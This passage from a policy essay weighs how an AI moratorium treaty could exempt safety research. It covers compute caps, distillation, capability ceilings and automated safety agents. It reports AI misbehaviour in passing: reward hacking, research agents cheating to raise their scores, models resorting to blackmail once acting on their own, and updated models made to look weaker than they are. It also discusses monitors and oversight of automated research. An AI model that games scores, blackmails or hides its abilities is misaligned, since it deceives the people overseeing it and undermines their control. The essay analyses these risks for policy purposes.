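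The threefold figure is an average from a period of unrestricted research. A moratorium that also restricted research into better methods should slow the gains, though they can come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models alone cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2. Post-training efficiency may also improve at a different rate. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the data they needed 28-fold by choosing better examples, though only for one kind of misbehaviour.

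Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. That is the cost of getting answers from a model, so cheaper chips and more efficient ways of running models can lower it without any change in training. Using the figure to adjust a training cap would shrink the cap in response to price drops that may have nothing to do with training.

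Baker suggested in 2023 that governments update compute thresholds as methods improve. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body lower them immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve. If they disagree, the higher cap returns. A better rule would lower the cap automatically each year unless both governments agreed to keep it. They could base that decision on the medium-sized training runs that inspectors already monitor under the draft. In the fifth year in the table, the reduced budget would still be enough to do the 85-million-token safety run twice.

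### Hard cases

#### A safety fix that also improves reasoning

Some safety fixes inherently improve ability. The Chen study counted hallucination, in which a model makes claims its source does not support, and reward hacking, in which it exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A model that stops doing either is more useful and will probably complete more real tasks. A ban on every gain in ability would forbid some of the most valuable fixes.

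The moratorium could instead set a ceiling for named abilities, such as AI research, hacking and advanced scientific reasoning. If an update exceeded the ceiling, the developer would have to keep using the old version until an agency decided whether to allow the update. If the old version were unsafe and the new one too capable, the agency might have to withdraw both.

#### Distillation into a smaller model

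Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers have good reasons to distill a large model into a smaller one, which is cheaper to run and fits on older chips. But the smaller model has new weights, so a simple cumulative count would start at zero. It is also easier to steal, hide and run.

Counting all the computation behind the larger model would ban nearly all distillation. A compromise would count only the operations used to generate the larger model's answers and train the smaller model on them, and would require the smaller model to be no better than the larger one. Distillation for a different developer should need separate approval, since it can give that developer abilities it did not have. A reduced version of an existing design can add a new capability, as the W76-2 warhead did.

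#### Tests of an unreleased model

The draft treaty treats any further training of a model completed before the moratorium as post-training, so the developer could keep improving it within the lower cap. This rewards developers who finish a large run before the deadline, much as France finished its last nuclear tests just before signing the test ban.

Banning all tests of unreleased models would be worse, because their dangers would remain unknown. Developers could register these models by a fixed date and then question them at a declared site. They should not retrain or release a model, or use it for AI research, until an agency has seen the results.

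#### Automated safety researchers

AI agents that do safety research are both valuable and dangerous because they speed up AI research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. Humans may need such methods to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, but a developer could also use them to train a stronger model where nobody can supply correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents achieved 97 percent of the improvement that correct answers would have given. This took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

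The agents in the Chen study also tried to raise a score. If someone replaced the safety tests with programming or mathematics tests, much the same system could search for ways to make a model more capable. Inspectors should therefore look at the score the agents are trying to raise, which the developer has to write down in code, as well as the developer's stated purpose for the project.

Reading the agents' work is much harder. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports on three projects at the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read the logs often formed wrong impressions. The agents also sometimes cheated to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of their 1,601 cases, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a lucky result.

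A moratorium could begin by permitting automated research only on listed faults, in small models, with objective tests. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything. This is a reason to be stricter about open-ended work. Governments should not lift a moratorium on the strength of automated research alone.

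### Choosing a drafting method

The four main drafting methods give different answers to these cases:

| Case | Purpose test | Compute limit | Capability ceiling | Closed list with notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fix that improves reasoning | Legal | Legal if small | Illegal if tests detect too large a gain | Legal if the method is listed |
| Distillation | Depends on the reason | Legal if small | Legal if the new model is no better | Illegal unless listed |
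| Training a copy in a dangerous skill | Legal | Legal if small | Illegal | Legal at a declared site, if listed |
| Questioning an unreleased model | Legal | Legal | No approved version to compare it with | Legal after registration |
| Automated safety research | Legal | Misses the computation that runs the agents | Covers only the models they train | Legal for listed tasks |

A moratorium that permitted work based on its purpose would allow nearly everything a developer could describe as safety work. The failed British and French proposal to exempt nuclear safety tests is a reason not to rely on purpose, because nobody could have verified what a test was for. Requiring developers to declare their purpose is still useful, since a false declaration can be an offence in itself.

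A compute limit is easier to check. The draft treaty cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent, and that treaty's limit proved workable after the joint measurements of 1988. But unlike a limit in kilotons, a fixed compute limit would allow more over time, as each operation comes to achieve more. In the failed private talks before the CTBT, the parties each wanted a threshold that suited them. AI companies and their governments would do the same, and the proposed training caps already differ by a factor of 1,000.

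A capability ceiling comes closest to limiting what a moratorium is meant to control. President Obama's 2010 rule on refurbished warheads was similar, but it did not prevent the dispute over whether the W76's new fuze was a new capability. An AI agreement could avoid some such disputes by specifying the tests and permitted scores in advance and having outsiders run the tests. But the tests could not rule out abilities that nobody had thought to test for, and developers would have a reason to make an updated model look weaker than it was.

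A closed list of permitted activities would make everything else illegal, which avoids some of the loopholes that the State Department feared from a definition of a nuclear explosion. Advance notice of the chemical explosion in Nevada in October 2023 gave a senior Russian official grounds for accepting an innocent explanation, which is a good precedent for giving notice under an AI moratorium. The American analysis of the CTBT is a poor model for the list because it includes "similar experiments" without defining them.

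The draft treaty already has a version of this method for runs above 10²². Developers must submit their code, data and expected number of operations, and may use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Chen and colleagues' experiment used a comparable procedure. The agents had to describe each method before seeing any results, and an AI monitor rejected the method if the code did something materially different.

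A closed list of permitted activities is the best foundation, because if the drafters overlook something, the list blocks useful work rather than permitting dangerous work. It needs a cumulative compute limit, since developers could scale up a listed activity, and a capability ceiling to catch unexpected gains. Its main drawback is delay, so developers should be able to make urgent security fixes immediately and report them within a day, provided the weights do not change. If the model itself has an urgent fault, they could restrict or withdraw it while they wait for approval.

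### How broad should the exemption be?

A narrow exemption could leave people using models with known faults. The blackmail problem at Anthropic appeared only after models had begun to act on their own, so developers cannot expect to finish safety training before release. Researchers could also lose skills they no longer practise, which is one reason the United States pays for experiments at its weapons laboratories. Amodei adds that AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against other AI systems that were built carelessly.

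A moratorium that stops alignment researchers from training models could also be hard to end. The draft treaty suggests lifting its restrictions once these researchers have a record, over years, of solving the relevant problems, and they would struggle to build that record without training models.

Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until about 2040, takes the broader approach. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, argues that the amount of safety work done during a slowdown matters more than the slowdown's length. The plan would make frontier training data centres publish what they do, including their training methods and alignment techniques, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Rivals could then check the permitted work, but they could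 also copy any method that made training more efficient, which would weaken a fixed compute cap faster. The draft treaty instead forbids publishing the research it prohibits.

The main reason to keep an exemption narrow is the risk of automating AI research. Lermen (2026) cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named this as one of the most severe and urgent risks. An exemption for "safety research" could allow a company to build a system that automates AI research and then use it for something else. The draft treaty's team also doubts that early human-level AI systems could solve the alignment problem quickly, or that anyone could be confident of controlling them. The low cost of safety retraining is another reason for caution, because a developer could make a model more dangerous on an equally small budget.

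The exemption can partly reconcile these arguments by allowing a broad range of safety methods while tightly limiting computation and automated research, since the successful retraining described here needed only a small fraction of the draft treaty's cap. Work that needs more could draw on a reserve if both governments approved each run. This would slow the study of faults that appear only after days of work, and the delay would do the most harm if those faults turn out to be the dangerous ones.
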